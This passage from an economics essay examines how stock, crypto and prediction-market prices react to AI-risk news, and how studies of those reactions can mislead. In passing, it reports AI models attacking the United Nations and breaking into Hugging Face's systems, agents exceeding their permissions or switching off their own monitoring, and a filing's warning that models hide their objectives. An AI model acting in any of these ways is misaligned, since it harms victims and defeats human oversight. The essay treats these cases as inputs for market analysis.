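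Stocks fell on Monday, September 28. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) mentions the war with Iran and a rogue OpenAI model's attack on the United Nations. An event study would therefore have to separate the effects of a pause, the attack and the war on that day's share prices. Chip investors also had a reason to stay calm, since Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

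The pause lasted eleven days, until October 1, or about 3% of a year. OpenAI had presumably already bought or rented the chips it left idle. If investors care about chip sales, a short pause by one lab should matter much less to them than a lasting slowdown by several. A small price reaction would be consistent with that, but also with investors not worrying about control risk at all.

A government order would be a better test of policy risk. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Anthropic had no listed shares, and no citable closing prices are available to show how investors in its part-owners, Amazon and Alphabet, reacted. A comparison of share prices would still be worth making. If investors saw the order as a problem for Anthropic alone, Amazon should have fallen and OpenAI's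 backers, such as SoftBank, should have gained. If they expected more such orders, the backers of both labs should have fallen. SpaceX's very large listing on the same day would complicate the comparison, because funds may have sold other technology shares to buy into it.

On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Again, no citable share price isolates the reaction. The proposal was also less surprising than Amodei's essay, because Altman had publicly supported slower development for eleven weeks. Share prices would already have reflected much of what investors expected to come of his support.

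## Whether stocks exposed to AI-risk news earn a premium

An event study can't detect a fear that investors have held for years, because the price already reflects it. But the fear should still affect average returns. If a share tends to do badly when AI risks grow, investors will buy it only at a lower price, which raises its average return.

The share in the earlier example was worth 25 times its annual dividend. If investors decide that its AI risks call for an extra return of half a percentage point a year, the discount rate rises from 6% to 6.5% and the price falls by 11%, to about 22 times the dividend. An event study would measure that fall, while a study of risk premia would measure the extra return afterward, which lasts as long as investors stay worried. Shen looked for this premium in US shares, using ten years of newspaper coverage of AI risk.

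### Which risks should earn a premium

A risk that affects only one company should earn no premium, since investors with large portfolios would buy the shares until any extra return was gone. In the standard theory, each type of news adds to a share's expected return as follows:

$$E[R_i]-R_f=\sum_{g}\beta_{i,g}\,\lambda_g+\text{premia for other risks}$$

$R_f$ is the safe interest rate, and $\beta_{i,g}$ measures how strongly share $i$ moves with news of type $g$. The price of risk, $\lambda_g$, is the extra average return per unit of beta. It should be zero for risks that investors can diversify away. It can be negative, because investors accept lower returns on shares that rise when things go wrong.

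Of the seven domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository, Shen expected misinformation to be the most likely to earn a premium, because it can change politics and regulation for many industries. The domain of AI system safety and failures seemed less likely, because most technical failures so far have hurt particular systems and their users. Shen accepts that such failures could eventually affect the whole economy.

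### From newspaper articles to betas

Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from January 2016 to December 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "chatbot", and one of 139 words related to risk or uncertainty. Their share of the Journal's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

The next step was topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, called topics, and treats each article as a mixture of them. It produced 18 topics. Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles for each topic, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an additional reviewer, and kept the 14 topics where at least five of the 20 articles discussed harm from AI.

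To connect topics with risks, Shen used a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Shen used these to score how similar each topic's 50 most likely words were to each of the repository's 24 subdomains, relative to the scores of random words, and then converted each topic's scores into weights that add up to 100%.

The factor for domain $g$ on day $t$ is

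$$F_{g,t}=\sum_{d}\sum_{k}\theta_{d,k}\,p_{k,g}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of article $d$ that belongs to topic $k$, and $p_{k,g}$ is the weight that topic $k$ gives to the domain. Topic 2, for example, gives 36% of its weight to misinformation, 30% to misuse and 34% to socioeconomic harm. An article that is half about Topic 2 therefore adds 0.18 to that day's misinformation factor through this topic.

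Only surprises should move prices, so Shen removed the part of each day's value that the previous day's value predicted. Shen then estimated each share's beta by regressing its daily returns, usually over the previous three months, on these surprises and on standard factors such as the market's return.

Shen matched each day's news with the next trading day's returns, to avoid using articles that appeared after the price had moved. But share prices often react to news within hours, so the betas may miss much of the reaction.

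### The misinformation premium

Each month, Shen sorted shares into five groups by beta and measured how much the highest-beta group outperformed the lowest over the next month. The table shows the average gap from April 2017 to December 2025. Alpha is the part of the gap that the five factors and momentum don't explain. T-statistics are in parentheses.

| Domain | Topics behind the factor | Monthly gap | Monthly alpha |
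|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 4 | −0.47% (−1.31) | −0.33% (−0.87) |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.43% (1.52) | 0.57% (2.23) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 5 | 0.37% (1.10) | 0.44% (1.65) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | −0.20% (−0.52) | −0.10% (−0.31) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 0 | no factor | no factor |

The other two domains, discrimination and human–computer interaction, also have no factor.

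The misinformation alpha ranges from 0.49% to 0.57% a month, depending on which standard factors Shen controlled for. This is a large premium, about 6% to 7% a year. But only two of the five alphas are significant at the 5% level, and the return gap before adjusting for these factors is not significant. The alpha for misuse is not much smaller, so this test alone is weak evidence that misinformation differs from other AI risks.

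Shen's second test gave clearer results. For each month, it compared the returns of about 3,700 shares with their betas on all four factors at once, then averaged the monthly estimates of the price of risk. The price of misinformation risk was positive and significant at the 5% level in all 30 versions of the test, which used different beta windows and controls. The prices of the other three risks were never significant, even at the 10% level. The 30 results are far from independent, because the versions reuse the same news and largely the same returns. The result also holds in the months before ChatGPT's release, so the AI boom that followed can't fully explain it.

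My main doubt would concern the betas, which hardly lasted.

When Shen sorted the shares, the highest and lowest groups differed in misinformation beta by 0.0916, but the following month they differed by only 0.0044, about 5% as much. Most of the apparent difference in exposure was therefore noise, and it is hard to see why investors would demand 6% a year for the rest. In the study's favor, misinformation was the only factor for which the five groups stayed in the right order.

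### Why the factor mostly tracks AI policy

The label "misinformation" is misleading. The factor uses only Topic 2, so it equals the daily amount of Topic 2 coverage multiplied by 0.36. The topic's most likely words include "trump", "president", "tiktok", "election", "policy" and "government". Multiplying by a different number would not change the ranking of shares or the significance of the alphas, so the premium would be the same under any other label.

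Shen found that some of the factor's early peaks came from articles about deepfakes and fake accounts, but the later ones came mostly from articles about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, a White House executive order, the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety) and technology companies' voluntary commitments.

Shen therefore treats a rise in the factor as good news, because it tends to mean clearer rules. Shares with high betas do well when the rules become clearer and badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors want a premium for holding them. Companies with high betas also tend to expand their assets faster, which is consistent with this explanation because regulatory uncertainty matters more to a company that is investing heavily.

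This is plausible, but Shen did not predict the sign of the premium in advance. A burst of articles about a draft law could also mean the rules are uncertain. High-beta shares would then do well when uncertainty grows, so they should earn less than other shares.

The premium is positive, which is at least evidence that it doesn't simply reflect fear of misinformation. If more coverage meant more danger, shares that rose with coverage would insure investors against that danger and earn lower returns. The premium more likely reflects concerns about policy, which also moved share prices when AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026.

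### Why the study can't settle whether control risk earns a premium

Control risk belongs to the domain of AI system safety and failures, but that domain had no weight in any of the 14 topics. Shen therefore didn't build a factor for it, estimate betas or test for a premium, so the study doesn't show whether control risk earns one.

The Journal did cover the subject, despite its zero weight. One headline that Shen gives as an example of AI-risk news is about a "godfather of AI" who still worried about human extinction. Such an article could affect the factors only as news about privacy, misinformation, misuse or socioeconomic harm, because no other domain had any weight.

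The formula for the weights also assigns zero to any subdomain that scores at least one point below a topic's best match, even if that subdomain matches the topic well. Safety could have come a fairly close second for some topics and still received no weight.

A factor for the whole domain would measure control risk poorly, because the domain also covers unreliable software, decisions that nobody can explain and the welfare of AI systems. A better test would use only articles about AI acting against its operators' intentions.

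Even that test would miss a fear of extinction that raised the required return on every stock equally, because subtracting the returns of one group of stocks from those of another cancels out the increase.

The sample also ends in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investors had much less reason to think about control risk during those ten years than they have had since.

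Adding the data for 2026 wouldn't help much yet. The t-statistic of 2.23 implies that the monthly gap between high-beta and low-beta shares has a standard deviation of about 2.6%. If a control-risk factor were equally noisy, a premium of 0.5% a month would need about nine years of data to become significant at the 5% level. With five months of data, only a premium above 2.3% a month would be significant.

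Early results could make a positive premium look negative. If investors became more afraid in 2026, the most exposed shares would have fallen first and earned their premium later. In the example at the start of this section, the extra half a percentage point a year would take more than 20 years to make up for the 11% fall.

### What companies disclose about AI risk

Investors can demand a higher return from the most exposed companies only if they know which companies those are. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual filings by US companies and finds that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many of the disclosures were generic.

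British reports show the same pattern. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% said anything substantive about it. Seven reports in the whole collection disclosed actual harm.

For 1,901 AI incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company's filings had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether its next filing did. In half of the cases, neither the earlier filings nor the next one mentioned it. The share of such cases fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

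Companies seem to have disclosed new risks more because they were following a general trend than because they were learning from their own failures. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year after it had a similar incident. The matching is also generous, since one sentence in an Alphabet filing that lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination and cybersecurity counts as disclosing several types of risk.

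Investors may learn little from a company's filing, as a case at Meta shows. In April 2026, hackers tricked the company's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in its January filing that its AI work "may introduce" new vulnerabilities. In the filing after the attack, it changed this to "have introduced" and added a reference to AI agents, but according to Allmendinger and colleagues it did not acknowledge that the risk had become real. Of all 1,901 incidents, only 23 led a company to revise its warning to refer to the specific technology, product or harm.

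Filings cover system failures best, but that category consists of security flaws, false information and unreliable performance. It doesn't include AI that pursues its own goals, so the high coverage is weak evidence of whether companies disclose control risk.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on October 26, 2026, is much more direct. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models operating outside the company's intended controls, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also says that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure whether they are aligned with human aims. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

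The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is a poor measure of candor, because companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down the danger.

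Investors who bought the shares in November therefore had a public warning about control risk, but a warning is hard to price without a probability and a date. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1% a year, which by the earlier arithmetic would lower the price of a share worth 25 times its dividend by 20%. Spread over fifty years, it is only 0.2% a year and would lower the price by about 5%.

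To judge the risk of smaller disasters, investors need other information, such as how often a company's AI agents exceed their permissions, how quickly its staff can stop them and who would pay for the damage. Both the companies that build AI and those that use it would need to disclose this.

The prospectus also warns that a serious incident at any leading lab could hurt Anthropic, as Ortutay reports. If so, owning shares in several AI developers offers less protection against such an incident than against an ordinary product failure, and control risk could earn a premium even without any threat of extinction. But if investors can't tell which companies are most exposed, they may demand the same premium from all AI companies, and comparing those companies would not reveal it.

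## Crypto tokens and prediction markets

A prediction market contract can cover a single event, such as an AI system escaping control and causing $100 million of damage, whereas a company's share price combines the risk of losing control of AI with everything else that affects the company's value. Crypto exchanges list tokens issued by AI-related projects and contracts that track the value of private AI labs. Both trade around the clock, so their prices can react to news at weekends, when stock exchanges are closed.

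### What an AI token is

An AI token is a cryptocurrency whose issuer describes its project as related to AI. According to *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies* (Ante and Demir, 2024), the three most valuable projects at the end of 2022 were Numeraire, a hedge fund that crowdsources its predictions; Fetch.ai, which makes autonomous agents for blockchains; and SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services.

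Token holders can usually spend their tokens on a project's services and sometimes vote on its rules, but unlike shareholders, they generally have no right to its profits. They have even less claim on the profits of OpenAI, which is a separate company. ChatGPT might have hurt SingularityNET by competing with the services on its marketplace.

Tokens can rise after good news about AI simply because more people want to own something with AI in its name. The same thing happens with shares. BigBear.ai and SoundHound AI rose after ChatGPT came out, although neither company had any connection with it (Saggu and Ante, 2023, *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets*).

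### Tokens after the release of ChatGPT

Ante and Demir studied ten tokens, after leaving out five that traded less than $20,000 a day. They fitted a market model to 100 days of earlier returns, with Bitcoin in place of a stock index. The average abnormal return was 2.7% on the day ChatGPT launched. The cumulative abnormal return reached 18% after one week and 42% after two. More than half of the two-week gain came on the ninth day after the launch, when the tokens rose 22.6%. Ante and Demir suggest the gain came this late because public awareness of ChatGPT, measured by Google searches, was still growing.

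The paper reports almost no relationship between the tokens and Bitcoin, with a beta of only 0.04. That is very unusual for cryptocurrencies, and a data error probably explains it. The paper gives Bitcoin's worst day in the second half of 2022 as −10.2% and its best as +15.5%, but Bitcoin lost about 15% on November 9, as the crypto exchange FTX was collapsing, and regained about 10% the next day. The signs appear to be reversed, as they would be if the Bitcoin prices were listed in reverse date order. Matching those prices with token prices listed in the correct order would also make the correlation disappear.

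The mistake probably doesn't change the main result much. By Saggu and Ante's figures, Bitcoin rose only about 1% over nearly the same two weeks, so there was little market movement to subtract. The result's statistical significance is less certain, because the test treats the ten tokens as independent when many of them tend to move together.

In a better comparison, Saggu and Ante compared a narrow group of 16 AI tokens and a broad group of 86 each with the largest other cryptocurrencies between October 2022 and January 2023. Comparing changes before and after ChatGPT's launch works only if the AI tokens and the other coins would otherwise have moved in parallel, and tests of that assumption gave mixed results. So they used a synthetic comparison, which gives more weight to the coins whose earlier returns best matched those of the AI tokens, and to the days before the launch that best matched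 the period after it.

The narrow group gained between 10.7% and 15.6% relative to the comparison in one month, and between 35.5% and 41.3% in two. The broad group's statistically significant gains were about 6% to 7% in one month and 10% to 13% in two. For the narrow group, the one-month estimates are at most about two standard errors from zero, and some of the significance levels in the paper don't match its own standard errors. The two-month estimates are much stronger, at nearly four standard errors from zero. But the second month brought other AI news, including Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so the two-month gains can't all be attributed to the launch.

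A simple before-and-after comparison shows a gain of 32% over two months, but the gain disappears when Saggu and Ante control for each token's market value. This weakens the result less than it seems to, because a token's market value is its price times the number of tokens. Controlling for it therefore removes much of the price increase that the study is meant to measure.

Small investors seem to have driven the gains. After the launch, the 16 tokens tended to rise on days when more people searched Google for "AI" or "ChatGPT". Other cryptocurrencies showed no such pattern, and neither did the AI tokens before the launch. Stories on financial news wires, whose readers are mostly professionals, had a much weaker link with token prices.

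*A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) lists two more studies of AI-related crypto assets after the launch, and interprets the gains as a sign that investors recognized AI's potential. Investors may have recognized it, but they could do so without any good reason to think a token would benefit, so the size of the gains is a poor measure of how much money they expected AI to make.

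If attention drives token prices, bad news about AI could raise them, because a frightening incident also makes people search for "AI". A fall wouldn't be clear evidence of fear either. Ballis and Anastasiou (2023), in *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, found that in the months after the launch, traders in AI tokens tended to copy one another when prices fell. A small drop after an incident could therefore grow without traders learning anything new.

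### Crypto during the slowdown sell-off

The data in these token studies end by February 2023, so they don't cover traders' reactions to the control incidents of 2026. On September 14, 2026, when the call to slow AI development pushed down chip shares, the broader crypto market rose. Bitcoin gained 1.9% to $78,280 and ether gained 2.1%, while Nasdaq 100 futures fell 1.65%, according to 金融界's *AI 巨头喊停研发，比特币逆势站稳 7.8 万美元* (2026). Only six of the coins in the CoinDesk 100, a broad crypto index, fell.

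This is weak evidence about AI. Bitcoin owners earn nothing from chip sales, so a slowdown gives them little reason to sell. The price had also been rising since August, when it stood at $64,000, partly because traders who had bet against Bitcoin had to buy it back. Gold, which investors often buy when frightened, fell 0.8%, but a stronger dollar could explain that.

AI tokens would be a better test. They should have fallen with Nvidia if their owners see them as a stake in AI progress, or risen with Bitcoin if they mostly follow the crypto market. A researcher would need to subtract the general crypto rally and check whether the call for a slowdown led to more Google searches for AI.

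### Contracts that track OpenAI and Anthropic

A more direct way to bet on a private lab is a perpetual future, a contract on an asset's price that has no end date. A trader who expects OpenAI to become more valuable puts down a deposit and buys the contract. She gains or loses money as the contract's price changes, but never owns any of OpenAI. If the contract trades above a reference price, buyers regularly pay sellers a fee called funding, which encourages selling and moves the contract's price back toward the reference.

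The reference can be the share price for a listed company, but private labs have no share price, so the platform needs an estimate of the company's value. The crypto platform Ventuals used estimates from the data provider Notice. At one point Notice valued Anthropic at about $934 billion while traders were paying a price that implied more than $1,060 billion, according to Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic*. The annual rate in the title equals about 1% of the value of the bet every hour.

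If Anthropic had been a listed company, professional traders would have sold the contract, bought the shares and collected the fees at little risk. Few people could buy Anthropic's shares, so the gap between the two prices was much harder to close. In such a market, a price change may reflect only a shortage of sellers.

Ventuals closed its OpenAI and Anthropic contracts in June 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Ventuals Exit Costs Hyperliquid Two High-Profile AI Markets*. It settled the OpenAI contract at a price implying a valuation of $1.34 trillion. Traders therefore couldn't use these contracts to react when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems the next month.

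Trading continued elsewhere on a small scale. On November 2, outstanding bets totaled $85.8 million on Anthropic and $27.8 million on OpenAI (EconoTimes' *Binance Held 84% of Anthropic-Linked Perpetual Open Interest* (2026)). The Anthropic figure is less than 0.01% of the company's value when it listed later that month.

The prices were plausible, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026) reports that two days before the listing, outstanding bets on Anthropic had grown to about $422 million, and the contracts implied a company value of about $1.7 trillion. That was well below the roughly $2.0 trillion implied by the shares' first trade, but close to the value implied by their price a few hours later.

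After the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June, a perpetual contract on the company fell 3.7%, to an implied valuation of about $1.63 trillion, according to the news aggregator Zippfeed. That was a loss of roughly $60 billion, but the contract had earlier traded above $1.8 trillion, so it had already lost more than $60 billion before the order. Zippfeed attributes the 3.7% fall to concern about regulation, which is a policy risk rather than a control risk.

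A much larger fall had no such order behind it. Binance's Anthropic contract lost 8.8% over October 14 and 15, when investors were dealing with higher US inflation and expensive financing for AI projects (EconoTimes' *Binance Anthropic Perpetual Drops 8.8% Over Two Sessions* (2026)). OpenAI was disclosing cases of misbehaving agents around the same time, so the fall could easily be attributed to fear of rogue AI. Daily prices alone give no good way to choose between these explanations.

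A contract on OpenAI should be only slightly more sensitive to OpenAI's troubles than SoftBank's shares are. If OpenAI is worth $1.34 trillion, a $100 billion fall in its value should lower the contract's price by 7.5%, compared with about 6.5% for SoftBank's shares. But SoftBank's other investments don't affect the contract. The contract could also help explain SoftBank's plunge on September 14. If a loss of value at OpenAI caused the whole plunge, the contract should have fallen by about 12%.

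Weekend trading is another advantage. Dario Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and by the time stock exchanges opened on Monday, investors were also reacting to higher oil prices. Perpetuals on shares and indexes could show how prices moved in the first hours after the essay. Hyperliquid Policy Center's *Unlocked* reports that when such contracts on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid moved by more than 1% over a weekend, the underlying market reopened in the same direction 94.9% of the time. On average, about 83% of the weekend move carried over. The organization has an interest in making Hyperliquid look useful, but these figures are easy to check against public prices.

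### How a betting price becomes a probability

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to profit on average by buying the contract for less than 30 cents or selling it for more. If enough people trade on their beliefs, the price in cents should end up close to the probability in percent.

That ignores the interest a seller gives up while she waits. She puts up the difference between the contract's price and $1, and gets the whole dollar if the event doesn't happen. Suppose the event is almost impossible, the contract lasts four years, and bonds pay 4% a year. A seller who receives 14.5 cents puts up 85.5 cents and almost certainly gets $1 after four years, which is a return of 4% a year, the same as on the bond. At any lower price she would do better to buy the bond, so a price of 14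 cents can persist even if everyone knows the event won't happen.

More generally, if the probability is $q$, the interest rate is $r$ and the contract lasts $T$ years, the most a buyer should pay and the least a seller should accept are

$$p_{\text{buy}}=\frac{q}{(1+r)^T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{sell}}=1-\frac{1-q}{(1+r)^T}$$

The table gives these limits, in cents, for an interest rate of 4%.

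| Time until the contract ends | Seller's limit, event almost impossible | Buyer's limit, 5% chance | Seller's limit, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 year | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| 4 years | 14.5 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| 10 years | 32.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |

The price of a contract that ends in three months is a good guide to the probability. But if the contract ends in ten years, traders who all agree on a 5% chance have no reason to correct a price anywhere between 3 and 36 cents. The problem disappears if the platform pays the full market interest rate on money tied up in bets, as Kalshi, a US exchange, has at times tried to do. If the platform pays 3% when bonds pay 4%, the seller in the four-year example still needs 3.8 cents.

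Demand for insurance can also push a contract's price above the probability of the event. If a disaster would halve everyone's consumption, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much afterward, using $\gamma=2$ as in the earlier example. People would then pay extra for a contract that pays out in the disaster. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays one dollar in a disaster with a 5% chance would cost 0.05 × 4 / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95), or about 17 cents, instead of 5 cents. A $100 million accident is too small to noticeably reduce total consumption, so this distortion shouldn't affect contracts on ordinary incidents.

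### Bets on releases and bets on incidents

Polymarket, a crypto-based market, and Kalshi take real-money bets, and both have offered contracts on which lab will have the top-rated model at the end of a month. Manifold uses play money. Forecasters on Metaculus mostly compete for points and reputation, so long-term forecasts don't tie up money that could be earning interest, but careless forecasters don't lose money either.

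Contracts on release dates can help researchers judge roughly how early an event window should start. Björkegren notes that a Polymarket contract on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to rise on August 3, 2025, four days before the release. This suggests that some information about the date had leaked. The contract didn't measure traders' expectations of the model's quality, and Björkegren adds that information about its quality had been emerging for months.

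A prediction market's price just before a release also helps to measure the surprise. In the first section's example, the release raised the share price by only 2 because investors already thought it 80% likely. A researcher who gets the 80% from a prediction market can divide the gain of 2 by the remaining 20% to recover the model's full value of 10.

Prediction-market contracts on AI model release dates could register an expected slowdown more cleanly than Nvidia's shares do. If traders believed in September 2026 that OpenAI would really slow down, the price of a contract on its next model appearing by the end of the year should have fallen. Oil prices and interest rates would have had little effect on that price. However, the fall wouldn't show whether traders agreed that AI was dangerous. A contract on whether Congress will pass an AI law has a similar limit, because it measures policy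 risk.

Bets on control incidents measure expectations of AI risk more directly. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, for example, resolves to yes if an AI system loses control and directly causes more than $100 million of damage in 2026. Misuse by people and harm from a system that works as designed don't count. In April 2026 the price implied a 22% chance.

Only about 23 people seem to have traded the contract, and the total volume was 2,900 units of play money. Manifold gives every new user 1,000 units, so three new users could have produced all of that volume with their starting balances. In a market this small, even a large price change might reflect one person's mood.

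The rules are also ambiguous. The Hugging Face attack probably wouldn't qualify on direct costs, since estimates for OpenAI's investigation ranged from $4 million to $15 million. But the contract also counts "economic harm from market disruptions". If shares fell sharply after an incident, traders could argue that the fall itself was economic harm, and the contract could then pay out because investors were afraid.

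Its background notes, which an AI system wrote, contain mistakes that may have made traders more pessimistic. According to the notes, AI incidents cost companies an average of more than $4.4 million each, apparently a garbled version of EY's estimate of about $4.5 million per company. The notes also list, among the events of 2024 and 2025, a chatbot answer that wiped out $100 billion of shareholder value, but this seems to be Alphabet's loss after the Bard demonstration in 2023.

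The April price came three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring a reaction, and a researcher would have to adjust it for the passage of time. If the chance of an incident is the same every day, a 22% chance in mid-April falls to about 14% by July 21 because less of the year remains. An unchanged price of 22% on July 22 would therefore have been a sign of greater worry.

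Judging from these markets, traders have reacted more clearly to releases than to incidents. AI tokens rose strongly after ChatGPT's release, but there is no comparable evidence of a reaction to a system escaping control. Traders may not have been worried, but it is just as likely that these markets were unsuited to showing worry, because token prices depend heavily on attention, Ventuals had closed its contracts a month too early, and hardly anyone was betting on the Manifold question. Hourly prices from July 21 and 22 for any contract on OpenAI would be more informative than another study of tokens after ChatGPT.

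### Why a bet can't reveal fear of extinction

These difficulties become much worse if the event is human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to its buyer, however likely she thinks it is, because she can never spend the dollar. A seller never has to pay out, but she would still want 14.5 cents for tying up her money for four years without interest. No price should therefore suit both sides, so any trades must come from people who are making a point, having fun or hoping to resell.

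A trader who fears extinction can still profit by reselling if others become frightened later. The price then depends on what traders expect other traders to believe, which may be very different from the probability of extinction. Awarding points instead of money doesn't solve the problem either, because a Metaculus forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at zero gets the best possible score in every future where people survive to score the forecast.

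A bet on extinction can work if the person who fears it gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote a book on superhuman AI with Nate Soares. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. At a real interest rate of 2%, that $200 was worth about $155 in 2017. Yudkowsky would gain on average if he spent the $100 right away and the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was above about 35%.

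This bet is in effect a loan at a high interest rate, so the argument about bond yields applies to it too. But its odds aren't a market price, because two people agreed on the terms, both had reputations to consider, and $100 was too little to make either of them think hard about the exact odds.

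## How an event study of AI news can mislead

An event study can go wrong before anyone calculates an abnormal return, because the researcher first has to choose the events and decide what kind of news each one was.

### Choosing events because prices moved

People often remember an AI incident because a share price fell. The error in Google's Bard advertisement is famous because Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day, while few people remember the errors in Microsoft's Bing demonstration. A sample of well-known incidents would therefore show heavy losses even if the typical incident cost shareholders nothing.

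Chance alone produces many large share price falls. If the part of a share's daily return that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2%, the worst of 21 trading days will be a fall of about 3.8% on average. There is now so much AI news that anyone looking for some to explain such a fall will nearly always find it.

Researchers can choose dates in the same way. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the DeepSeek R1 episode to January 27, 2025, a week after the release, partly because of the market reaction. That is sensible in a study of public attention, but anyone who used the same date to measure Nvidia's loss would be relying on the loss to pick the day. Gong based his main regression on February 24, 2026, partly because that date produced the "strongest cross-sectional separation" between companies. Choosing the date this way makes the result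 look stronger than it is.

Choosing events by a rule that ignores prices keeps researchers from favoring news that moved the market. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, started with 106,248 headlines that a news service had tagged as cybercrime. They filtered these by language, company and keyword, used a language model to screen the rest, and checked the remaining 368 by hand. That left 270 headlines, which further exclusions, such as removing very small companies, reduced to 167 incidents at 73 companies. The news service may still have been more likely to report a hack if the victim's shares fell, but the researchers didn't add to that bias.

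### Dating the news

The right date for an event study is the day investors learned the particular fact under study. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth 2026), Hugging Face reported the July 2026 attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Investors learned of OpenAI's connection to the attack only on July 21.

Using the wrong date for OpenAI's incident would have produced a false result. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its models until July 20. Taboga reports that futures on OpenAI, which trade on crypto exchanges, fell 5.0% between the close on July 15 and the close on July 17, while those on Anthropic fell 1.8%. A researcher who dated the incident to July 16 could easily conclude that OpenAI's futures fell because the company had lost control of a model. The release of Kimi K3, also on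 July 16, is a much better explanation.

Leaks cause the opposite error, because the price moves before the official date. On March 26, 2026, Nolan (2026) revealed in Fortune that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released. Anthropic confirmed this and called the model "a step change". The article appeared late in the evening, so US shares could first react on March 27. An event study dated to the model's release would measure only the reaction to what investors did not already know.

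A price change before the event date is an unreliable sign of a leak. When a company joins the S&P 500, its shares tend to rise before the announcement, as if some investors already knew. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) found that this early rise disappears after a better adjustment for the kinds of companies that join.

Weekend news has a clear date, but its effect is hard to isolate because by Monday morning investors are reacting to two days of other news as well. Maréchal and colleagues dropped incidents next to long weekends. A study of AI news that dropped every weekend event would lose Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, so it may be better to keep such events and report the results with and without them. Where contracts trade around the clock, a researcher can instead measure the price change in the first few hours after the news.

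### Labelling danger and capability

An AI agent that gets around its limits shows that it is both dangerous and capable, and investors' reactions to the two can cancel out. In July 2026 the Associated Press treated the Hugging Face attack both as a sign of "blistering growth" in what AI can do and as a reason to worry about controlling it. A study that labels such an event only as a control incident could find little price movement and wrongly conclude that investors don't care about control.

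Labelling events after seeing the prices is worse. Suppose 20 ambiguous events have no effect at all, and daily noise has a standard deviation of 2%. If the researcher calls the events with falling prices "control incidents" and those with rising prices "capability news", the two groups' returns will differ by about 3.2 percentage points on average. A researcher can easily do this unintentionally, for example by remembering the attack on Hugging Face as frightening because they know AI shares fell that week.

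Instead of forcing each event into one category, a researcher can score it for both qualities and estimate

$$AR_i=a+b\,K_i+c\,D_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $K_i$ is how much event $i$ revealed about capability and $D_i$ is how much it revealed about danger. The coefficient $c$ then measures the reaction to danger among events that were equally impressive. This works only if some events are high on one score and low on the other. An agent that switches off its own monitoring, for example, may be alarming without showing much new ability. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the study needs about 2.8 times as many events to estimate $c$ as precisely as it could with uncorrelated scores.

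### A benchmark that reacts to the same news

After choosing and labelling the events, the researcher has to estimate how each share price would have moved without the news. Brattle gives an example of how an industry index can distort this estimate. When Intel disclosed delays in its chipmaking technology in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted an index that included it, so Intel's abnormal loss would look too large. If AMD made up 10% of the index and rose 17%, and Intel had a beta of one against the index, the error would be 1.7 percentage points.

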